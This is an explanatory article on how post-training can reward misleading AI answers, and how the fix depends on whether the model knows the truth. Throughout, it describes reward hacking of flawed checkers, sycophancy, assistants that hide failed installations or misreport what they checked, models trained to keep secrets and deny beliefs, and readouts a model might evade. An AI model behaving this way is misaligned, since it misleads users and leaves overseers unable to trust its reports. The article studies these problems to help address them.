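# How remedies for misleading AI answers depend on whether the model knows the truth

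## How training can reward answers that only look right

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, a first stage in which it learns to predict the next fragment across a very large body of writing. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, makes a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model had to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then continued with text about Arizona senators, gambling law and the protection of plant varieties. Developers therefore train models further, in stages together called post-training, in which a person or an automated system judges the outputs and the training makes the approved kind more likely.

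The evaluator that judges a model's answers during training may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another model. Evaluators make mistakes, and a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts earns the same reward as a right one. Over many rounds, training can produce a model that gives wrong answers the evaluator accepts. Sometimes such a model knows no more about the truth than the evaluator does, and sometimes it knows the truth but gives an answer that conflicts with it.

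### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. People can recognise success at many tasks for which nobody can write down a formula. So contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The program estimated what the contractors favoured and trained the robot or game player to score well by that estimate. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated figure that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgments.

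The estimate is called the reward model, and it is used because having a person judge every attempt would take too much time. The backflipping figure went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the human evaluator spent less than an hour giving feedback. The reward model scored the attempts that nobody watched.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to requests of many kinds. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on sample answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which took in a request and an answer and produced a single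 number. They adjusted it so that its numbers matched the rankings as closely as possible.

If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a person ranks A above B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%.

In the last step, the language model answered new requests, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty for moving far from the starting model limited this adjustment. Nobody ranked the answers in this step, so their truth affected the scores only to the extent that the contractors had noticed whether the answers they ranked earlier were true.

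RLHF still works well, and it does not generally make models less truthful. People preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should rest entirely on a supplied text, the trained models made things up about half as often as GPT-3, 21% of the time compared with 41%.

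RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. Another, as Lambert explains, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer against a key or runs its code against tests. This removes the human judgments and the reward model, but the evaluator can still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Some mathematics checkers reject correct answers written in a different notation from the key's ("0.5" instead of "1/2"), some test suites accept faulty programs, and researchers have got language models acting as judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

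### Three quantities that can come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that a model's "performance" can mean. The first is true correctness, which usually takes experts without a time limit to establish and is therefore too expensive to check at scale. The second is the human rating, given by an ordinary evaluator who has a few minutes to judge the answer. The third is the training reward, an automatic substitute for the human rating that usually comes from a reward model. Training directly optimizes only the training reward, so the human rating and true correctness change only to the extent that they are tied to it.

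Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and gets 60 right. Contractors have three minutes to rate each answer, which is too little time to look everything up. They approve 50 of the 60 right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. They approve answers that cite a book and page especially often, so the reward model learns to score such answers higher. During training, the language model then learns to cite a book and page in every answer, whether or not the book exists, without learning any history.

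| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Human rating (answers approved) | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Training reward (average predicted approval) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

The bottom row gives the contractors' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accept as right. It rises from 25% to 70% because the outputs have changed, even though the contractors are the same people working just as carefully. A developer who watched only the two middle rows would report a large improvement. Wen and colleagues tested for this pattern with real human evaluators and found it.

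This problem appeared in early experiments on training from human feedback. In one 2017 experiment, OpenAI reported, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem of an evaluator who sees only part of what happened and fills in the rest from prior beliefs. The paper proves that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, standard RLHF favours whatever behaviour looks best to that evaluator, even where other behaviour would be better. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user never sees them. If the user takes a clean screen as a sign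 of success, a hidden failure earns a higher rating than a visible one, and training teaches the assistant to hide failures.

### Random and systematic error

Evaluators' mistakes do not, on their own, train a model to give answers that only look right. Whether the mistakes follow a pattern matters far more. The contractors who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and training on their rankings still improved the model.

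*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in judging answers. Errors are random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, as when a contractor's finger slips now and then. Christiano and colleagues built this kind of error into their method by assuming a 10% chance that the human responds at random. Errors are systematic if the chance also depends on some other feature of the question and the answer, such as a keyword or a near miss, as when a contractor trusts page references.

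Random error by the evaluator does limited harm. If an evaluator flips 20% of its verdicts at random, it approves right answers 80% of the time and wrong answers 20% of the time. The advantage of being right shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60, but the model cannot raise a wrong answer's chance of approval above 20%. In general, the advantage is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate (the share of right answers that the evaluator rejects). As long as it stays above zero, theory predicts that training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

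Experiments with automatic checkers mostly support the idea that random errors average out. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and their model's score on a mathematics test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But this isn't guaranteed for any particular training run. A different model in the same experiment collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, and under a fixed training budget, random errors can lower the final accuracy as well as delay it.

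Systematic error behaves differently because the model's outputs can change to meet it. In the history example, a page reference lifts the approval of right answers from 83% to 95%, and that of wrong answers from 25% to 70%. On a question where the model cannot find the right answer, adding the reference is the one change that pays. Hiring more contractors does not help if they share the habit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the statistical point in a paper about whether stress distorts raters' choices. Independent errors centred on a stable judgment fade as labels accumulate, but a persistent push in one direction survives the averaging. (That stress produces such a push is their hypothesis, which they have yet to test.)

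Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums with several decimal terms, using a checker with a planted systematic error. It was accurate except that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the front of mostly sound working, and accuracy levelled off below that of a run with an accurate checker. When the word was "python", the model began to write imitation computer code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with an accurate checker. The share of wrong answers that a checker accepts at the start of training poorly predicted these outcomes, because that share rises as the model learns what triggers the error. A systematic error does not cause this damage if the model never produces the trigger, or produces it too rarely for training to reinforce it.

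Human evaluators have trigger words of their own, in effect. The best-studied is agreement: people tend to rate an answer more highly when it endorses what they already believe. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias of this sort gets from the ratings into the model. Let g be 1 when an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 when it does not, let r be the learned reward, and let β measure how hard the training pushes. For gentle training, the change in how often the model endorses the false belief is approximately

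β × Cov(g, r),

where the covariance runs over the answers that the model gave before this training. If endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, endorsement spreads. If the model almost always corrected the user to begin with, there is little variation for training to work on and little changes. The training amplifies a preference that was already in the ratings.

People sometimes call a fallible evaluator a "noisy observer". In connection with misleading answers, the term mainly refers to systematic errors, which training can exploit, rather than the fairly harmless random errors that "noisy" suggests.

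### Two explanations for a convincing wrong answer

The discussion so far applies regardless of what the model knows. A wrong answer that wins approval has two possible explanations, which differ in whether the model knew the answer was wrong.

In noisy-observer exploitation, training reinforces outputs on which the evaluator errs in the model's favour, and the model has no better access to the truth than the evaluator. For example, a pupil who never learned the date of a treaty might write a fluent paragraph around a guess and get the mark from a tired examiner. She learns that fluent paragraphs earn marks, but she could not give the right date even if asked directly.

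In a knowing misreport, the model represents the truth but gives an answer that conflicts with it. This is like a mechanic who finds that a repair has failed, notices that the warning light happens to be off, and tells the customer the car is fixed.

The reward depends on the output and the evaluator's reaction, so a bluff and a knowing falsehood with the same wording earn the same score, and if that score is high, training makes both more likely. The text of the answer may not distinguish them either. The software assistant that hides its error messages seems to be telling a knowing falsehood, since the error was in its input, but whether it knew depends on exactly how we define knowledge for a model. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be honest, but noted that measuring honesty would mean comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer, which they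 had no way to infer. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements were correct, which does not distinguish a bluff from a knowing falsehood.

Remedies fall into two groups. One improves the evaluator, with more time, stricter tests or help from other models, so that fewer wrong answers pass. The other is meant to extract the model's own knowledge, either by reading it from the network's internal activity or by rewarding the model for reporting it.

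When a laboratory catches its model giving a convincing wrong answer, it often won't know whether the model knows the right one. A model that knows the right answer could simply state it, but no way of asking will get it from a model that doesn't. The laboratory has to decide how to divide its effort among the remedies before it finds out which case it faces, and that decision depends on how much each remedy would help in each case.

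## What it means for a model to know the truth

The software assistant that hides its error messages had the error in its input, but a model can receive information without knowing what follows from it. In a simple version of this case, an assistant tries to install a program, the installation fails, and the assistant reports success. The false report could have come about in four ways.

The model may be missing information, meaning that the truth never reached it. For example, an installer might write its error message to a file that the assistant doesn't open, while everything the assistant does see looks the same as it would after a successful installation.

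A model may have information that determines the answer but be unable to work the answer out. The standard example is factoring a very large number. The number's digits determine its factors, but for a suitably chosen 600-digit number, nobody knows a method that would let an ordinary computer find those factors in a lifetime. An assistant that received its error report in a code it could not break would be in the same position.

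The model may have unused knowledge, meaning that it worked out that the installation failed but its message did not depend on this. In that case, a pattern of activity in the network reliably differs between failed and successful installations, but the assistant writes "Installation complete" either way because training has taught it to end every job with those words.

When the assistant uses its knowledge, its message depends on that pattern. It shows the user the log after a successful installation, but after a failure it leaves the log out and writes a reassuring summary.

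A model can produce the same false sentence whether or not it uses what it knows, but researchers can in principle tell the two cases apart by changing its internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain. Researchers find the internal state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and push it towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was using that state. If the assistant's message stays the same whether researchers set its record of the failure to true or false, it isn't using that knowledge.

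A model may answer wrongly because it lacks information or can't solve the problem. When training rewards such answers, this is noisy-observer exploitation. If the model knows the truth, its wrong answer is a knowing misreport, whether or not it used that knowledge to produce the answer. Only a misreport that uses the knowledge resembles what people ordinarily call deception.

Facts that a model picked up in pretraining do not divide sharply into those it cannot reach and those it knows but does not use. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model gets it right more than half the time on at least one of two tasks that supply the text leading up to it. It counts the fact as known only if the model passes the same mark on all four plain questions about it, two of which run in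 the reverse direction. A model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which band first played there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without time to reason before answering they could not recall 25–33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, so whether a model can work out an answer always depends on how much computation it is allowed.

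A model can fail to state a fact it recognises, even with no motive to hide it. *Inside-Out* (2025) pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher. In extreme cases, a model ranked every pair correctly but practically never produced the right answer, however often researchers sampled from it.

### The diamond in the vault

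*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known account of a model that knows more than its answers reveal. In its thought experiment, a vault protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a predictor that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best to them. Some of these sequences stop a thief, but others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good.

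The predictor seems to know about the fake, since it could hardly forecast the footage from a complicated sequence of actions without accounting for what those actions do to the diamond. The owner would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language. People can train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer hard questions honestly.

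Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For instance, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The translator would search those points for the diamond and report which description fits. A human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It infers what a person who saw the actions and the predicted footage would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

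The two reporters give the same answer in every simple case, because people judge those cases correctly. They give different answers when a theft is too clever for people to notice, which is when the owner most needs an answer. Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If the people labelling the cases miss a theft, training rewards the human simulator for repeating their mistake and penalises the translator for answering correctly.

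The human simulator is a case of unused knowledge. The predictor uses its knowledge of the theft to forecast the footage, but the simulator gives the same answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" whether or not the theft takes place, as long as the footage would look the same. A model can therefore use knowledge for one output and not for another.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu list signs that together make it hard to deny that a model knew the truth, though they don't define knowledge formally. The question is about something concrete, the model understands how people use the words in it, and the right and wrong answers are far apart. Some feature of the model's computation also reliably correlates with the fact being asked about, and this feature helps the model do its original task. A predictor that forecasts the fake's appearance on camera meets these conditions. A predictor that sees an encrypted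 message doesn't know the contents just by seeing it, because inferring them would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

### Observable and latent variables

A fact hidden from the questioner may also be hidden from the AI, although the vault story can suggest that the AI always knows it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines what is hidden separately for each party. It represents the world as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Arrows also run into each decision from the variables the decision-maker can immediately access. Those variables are observable for that decision, and all others are latent.

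In the main example, a model receives weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which are observable, but not sunshine, which is latent. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model can make an informed guess about it. The developers see the same reports, so sunshine is latent for them too. They can reward a correct answer about the temperature, but their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

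Something latent for one observer may be observable for another, or for the same observer later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had knowingly seen the planet. It became observable for Johann Galle in September 1846, when he pointed a telescope at the predicted position.

The "latent" in "latent knowledge", Friedl and colleagues point out, means latent for whoever is asking. For the AI, the same variable may or may not be latent. They imagine a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, and both receive the same data, but the operator sees a meaningless cloud of points where the drone's model can infer a wall. The weather model, by contrast, may have no better idea about the sunshine than its developers. An evaluator who cannot check an answer has learned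 nothing, from that alone, about whether the model knows it. (The definitions do not cover the large number and its factors, because Friedl and colleagues assume that everyone makes the best possible use of what they know.)

### Honesty, accuracy and indifference

Honesty is agreement between what a model says and what it believes, and accuracy is agreement between what it says and the facts. Friedl and colleagues, who call accuracy "truthfulness", make honesty precise. Let Y be the thing in question. The answer y is honest if, for every alternative value ŷ,

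P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations),

where the probabilities are the model's own. An honest answer is thus the model's best guess. It is honesty in this sense that, according to their impossibility theorem, feedback on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee.

An honest answer can be wrong in more than one way. In an example from the same paper, an honest football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and passes on one of their rare mistakes because he lacks the information to do better. Another honest referee has all the information he needs from linesmen who never err, but he overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them. A dishonest answer can also be accurate by luck, as when a model wrongly believes that an installation worked and claims that it failed.

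If honesty means giving one's best guess, an honest answer can still mislead. Suppose the weather model gives sunshine a probability of 40%, rain 35% and fog 25%. "The sun was shining" then counts as honest, although the model gives it a 60% chance of being false. The pupil who guesses about a treaty in fluent prose would also count as honest, provided she wrote down her best guess. Her confidence misleads the examiner, but the definition doesn't cover confidence. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that studying a model's degree of confidence would require a different definition of honesty.

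*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the speaker believes it to be false. This definition leaves out the intention to deceive, which everyday usage normally includes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to say something else.

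Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, apply Frankfurt's idea to language models by comparing what a model claims with what it believes. If the claims follow the beliefs, the model is sincere, even if those beliefs are mistaken. If the claims systematically reverse the beliefs, it is lying. If the claims hardly vary with the beliefs, it is indifferent to the truth. They also take up Hicks and colleagues' distinction between "soft" bullshit, which is mere indifference, and "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also misleads the audience about its motives.

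A model can be indifferent to the truth whether or not it knows what the truth is. In one experiment, an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. Sometimes the assistant's product data show that the cheapest item lacks the feature, and sometimes the data leave this unclear. Training on human feedback made the assistant much more likely to claim, in both conditions, that the item had the feature. When the data are unclear, the best the assistant can do is admit that it doesn't know. When the data show that the feature is missing, the assistant has the information it needs to answer correctly. A laboratory therefore can't choose a remedy based only on the diagnosis that a model is "just bullshitting".

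Some misleading answers contain no false statements. Liang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that praises an investment fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Cooney and colleagues would not call this a lie, since every statement may be true. But if the assistant left out the risks because it knew about them, it still used its knowledge to mislead, and checking each statement would reveal no error.

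### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant could open the error log but does not. Calderon and colleagues define factual knowledge as the ability to answer without external tools, so by their standard the assistant does not know that the installation failed. Friedl and colleagues' treatment of Neptune leads to the same conclusion, since the log's contents stay latent until the assistant looks. The assistant lacks the information, and examining its network will not reveal what the log contains. But if it writes "I checked the log and found no errors", it may well represent the fact that it never opened the log. It would then be knowingly misreporting what it checked, even though it does not know about the failure.

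A model can also hold a belief in one context and lack it in another. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user is female and to hide this. Asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one of these models chose feminine word forms. Asked directly whether it believed the user was male or female, it noted in its written reasoning that it knew the user was female and ought to deny it, and then replied that it had no information. This is used knowledge, since the belief was present at the moment of denial and shaped the reply. (The belief may be false of the actual user, but denying it is dishonest all the same.)

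Without that written reasoning, the case would be much less clear. The feminine forms would show that the model held a belief when translating, but it might not have used that belief when answering the direct question. Some earlier researchers counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context. Cooney and colleagues require the belief to be present in the context of the lie, which is the better rule for deciding what counts as a lie. A laboratory looking for the truth has reason to use the looser rule, because it could still extract knowledge that appears only in translation tasks.

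The hardest case is a model trained to repeat a falsehood. Cooney and colleagues note that a model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe otherwise and be lying, may have come to believe it, or may have learned the response as a reflex, with no sense of asserting anything false. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to show hidden behaviours, and for most they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

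A reflex to give a false answer may leave the model's old knowledge in place but unused. If training has instead changed what the model believes, it answers honestly but wrongly, and only outside evidence can correct it. Training can therefore turn a knowing misreport into ignorance, so a laboratory that finds knowledge in a model before a round of training cannot assume it will still be there afterwards.

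### Whether language models have beliefs

All of this assumes that a language model can believe something, which some philosophers and computer scientists deny. Murray Shanahan, for example, argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training selects for with how the resulting system works. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Likewise, a model may predict text better if it keeps track of what is true.

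This reply shows that models could have beliefs, not that they do. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets a stricter requirement, that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. Carrying information is not enough, since a tree's rings carry information about its age but the tree believes nothing. A state inside a network might instead follow what most people say, which would look like a belief about the truth wherever most people are right.

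Another objection is that models are so inconsistent that there may be no fact about what they believe. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, review findings that models act differently when researchers reword the same problem, and that their stated beliefs do not match their choices. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance and then turn down a bet on it at two to one. Smolin and Wilder answer that people show all these inconsistencies too, and that the useful test is whether attributing a belief helps to predict behaviour. For the most capable models in their study, a single degree of belief inferred from some of a model's answers predicted its other answers well.

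Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like state, which a state can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that a model which accepts "Paris is in France" rejects "Paris is not in France". It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for both cities and numbers. Finally, the model should use it in producing its output, so knowledge that the model doesn't use falls short of full belief.

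A laboratory choosing between remedies can use this graded notion without settling whether the model "really" believes anything. It needs to know whether some state in the model tracks the truth better than the evaluator does, and whether the model's answer depends on that state. If a state tracks the truth but the answer doesn't depend on it, the state is worth reading out. The inconsistency objection still applies where a model's answers change with every rewording, because there is then nothing stable to elicit.

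Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs belong to the underlying model, a single running conversation or a character that the model is playing. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs can change considerably while it reasons towards an answer. A test at the start of a conversation may therefore find that the model doesn't know a fact that it works out by the end.

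## Why a remedy's value depends on what the model knows

Extracting a model's knowledge can help only if the model knows the truth, but a better evaluator changes what training rewards whether or not it does. This difference comes from a limit in information theory, the way rewards work, and the existence of facts that nobody outside the model can check.

### A readout cannot add information

Let Y be the truth about some question, x the input that the model has received, and w its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Let r be any readout. It might be the model's answer, its written reasoning, or the output of a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activity. Then

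I(Y; r) ≤ I(Y; x, w).

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. The inequality follows from the data processing inequality (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*), which means that computing on data cannot increase the information they contain about something else. A model's outputs and internal states are all computed from its input and weights, perhaps with random draws unrelated to Y.

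Suppose an installation fails half the time, and the installer records each failure in a file that the assistant never opens. The assistant's input and weights are the same after a failure as after a success, so the right-hand side is zero. No prompt, probe or extra reasoning will identify the failures better than chance.

When a model has only partial information about the truth, that information limits how accurate any remedy can make its answers. Suppose the honest referee's linesmen are right 99% of the time, half the doubtful cases are offside, and the linesmen err equally often in each direction. Their signals then carry about 0.92 of the one bit he needs, and no way of questioning him will produce correct calls more than 99% of the time.

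The limit applies only if the readout adds no information. If the assistant opens the error file when someone questions it, the file's contents become part of x and the limit rises. A probe can also add information, because researchers usually train it on examples whose true answers they have looked up. The probe might learn that installations on Fridays tend to fail, then read the date from the model's internal activity. Its success would show that the model had registered the date, not that it knew about the failure.

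A high limit doesn't guarantee that the model knows anything. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. Xu and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, which counts only the information that a given set V of prediction methods can use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

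H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve when predicting Y from X. The less probability a method gave to the true outcome, the larger the penalty. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same figure for predictions made without X. For a reader who cannot break the code, usable information is close to zero before decryption and substantial afterwards. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the limit, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. A model that knows an answer has done this processing itself.

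In one experiment, a readout of models' internal activity identified the right answer far more often when the models knew it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction. The model version compares internal activity across the options of a multiple-choice question. When eight models were told to contradict what they knew, the readout picked the right option 70–87% of the time. On questions they didn't know, it was right 28–40% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

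Dingeto also tested models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and the readout fell to about its level on questions whose answers the models had never known. But other researchers found that light retraining can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, so some of the information must still have been in the weights, in a form neither the model nor the readout could use. A failed readout is therefore evidence that the model cannot currently produce the answer, but much weaker evidence that the information is gone.

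### Better evaluation changes what pays

The contractors in the earlier example approve 70% of wrong history answers because the answers cite a book and page. If they start looking up the references, they will stop approving answers with invented ones, whether or not the model knows the right date. A model that knows the date then does best by giving it. A model that doesn't know can only guess without the false reference or, if the scoring gives credit for it, admit ignorance. Checking references therefore leads to more right answers only when the model knows the date.

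An evaluator that is always right also creates an incentive to be honest. Friedl and colleagues imagine that an infallible video review checks the referee's decisions after the match and that he earns a reward for each correct one. His best policy is to call whatever he believes most likely, even though he loses the reward when his linesmen have misled him.

In their 2024 work on misleading answers, Wen and colleagues tried something close to this by rewarding a model only if its answer was correct or, for programming tasks, if its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, training did nothing to improve the model's explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. A laboratory that still judged success by ordinary ratings could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure.

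These results warrant caution. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* attributes a significant portion of the paper's findings to major bugs, and its reanalysis of one corrected experiment did not support the original claims. The post does accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

An evaluator can become more suspicious without becoming better informed. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the evaluator sees only a log of what an assistant did at a computer terminal. If the evaluator is too sceptical of successes that produce little output, the assistant is rewarded most for printing long, detailed logs, even though the evaluator would rather not read them when all has gone well.

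Every evaluator also has a limit to what it can check, and past that limit, training may produce something like the human simulator from the vault story. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, if the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable model ends up predicting the evaluator's verdicts. Even if every verdict during training is correct, the danger remains if the evaluator would misjudge cases outside the training set, such as computer code with a deliberately hidden flaw.

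### Facts that no evaluator can check

In the story of the diamond in the vault, the owner could install more cameras and hire more attentive guards. Christiano and colleagues recommend doing so but give two reasons not to rely on it. A sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat any particular set of sensors, and an owner who needs ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system is in an unstable position. An honest answer from the predictor would be enough, even if the owner didn't understand how the theft worked.

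This argument applies to the evaluators available at the time. A new instrument can let people establish a fact they couldn't before, as Galle's telescope did for Neptune. The owner could also refuse any plan too complicated to follow, which limits the damage without revealing where the diamond is. But Christiano and colleagues worry that systems choosing such plans will be effective enough that someone will use them anyway. When the model knows a fact that no available evaluator can establish, people can learn it only from the model's own knowledge.

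*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) contains both sides of the asymmetry. Its method has a model label a set of examples without any human labels. The method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict one another, then trains the model on them. One task was to say which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the method was right 80% of the time, as often as a model trained on the true labels.

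The team then designed a task the method could not do. They imagined someone who prefers any poem containing the word "sun" and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than random guessing. The word appeared in the poems, but nothing in the input or the weights indicated that this person cared about it. Presumably, the method would have worked if the prompt had included one sentence stating the preference.

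Trying to elicit an answer that a model doesn't know can also do harm, because many methods return an answer anyway. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy questions, on a mix of solutions to arithmetic problems and political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would score the arithmetic as clearly true or false and put the opinions in between. In every method tested, the arithmetic accounted for less than 60% of the spread in scores. A share of 50% would mean that the opinions received scores just as extreme as the arithmetic.

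The same team tested the methods on whether statements from a fact-checking website were accurate, and the results of most methods matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. Laboratories want to use these methods on questions without known answers, where such a failure could go unnoticed.

### Remedies in the four situations

Elicitation often works in models known to hold the answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple probes usually still recovered the right answer from these models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that several techniques helped an auditor uncover secrets that researchers had trained models to keep. But in both cases, the researchers had made sure the models had the knowledge. The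 table shows what to expect from each remedy when a model gives a wrong answer.

| Remedy | Information is missing | Model cannot work out the answer | Model knows but does not use its knowledge | Model uses its knowledge to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better evaluation | Makes bluffing pay less | Makes bluffing pay less | Makes the true answer pay, if the evaluator can check it | Makes the true answer pay, but subtler misreports may survive |
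| Reading the answer from internal activity | No answer to read | No answer to read | Can recover the answer | Can recover the answer, unless the model has learned to evade the readout |
| Rewarding honest reports | At best, an admission of ignorance | At best, an admission of ignorance | Can bring the known answer into the output | Can bring out the known answer, if misreporting does not pay more |
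| Supplying the missing information | Can correct the error | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Raising capability, or allowing more reasoning | No effect on this fact | Can correct the error | Little effect | May make misreports more convincing |

Supplying information and raising capability are the only remedies that can give the right answer to a model that doesn't know it. One can help where the other would not, as the honest referees show. The referee with fallible linesmen needs better linesmen, and improving his judgment would change nothing. The referee who imagines a bribe already has perfect reports, so he needs a better understanding of the world. For a language model, supplying information might mean giving the assistant access to the error file, while raising capability might mean letting it reason for longer. Further pretraining can do some of both, since it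 adds facts as well as skill.

Neither step gives a model a reason to report what it already knows. If a model knows the truth and misreports it, a laboratory that responds by building a more capable model may get the same misreport, written more fluently.

### Knowing that one does not know

A model that doesn't know the answer can still usefully report that its answer is probably wrong, which the argument so far has overlooked. For example, a model asked for a six-digit number in a sealed envelope has no information about the number, but it has very good reason to expect any guess to be wrong. If Z is whether the model's answer is correct, the limit on a readout of Z is I(Z; x, w). This limit can be high across a mix of envelope questions and easy ones, even though the model knows nothing about what any envelope contains.

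Models have some of this self-knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in which models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct, and larger models did this better.

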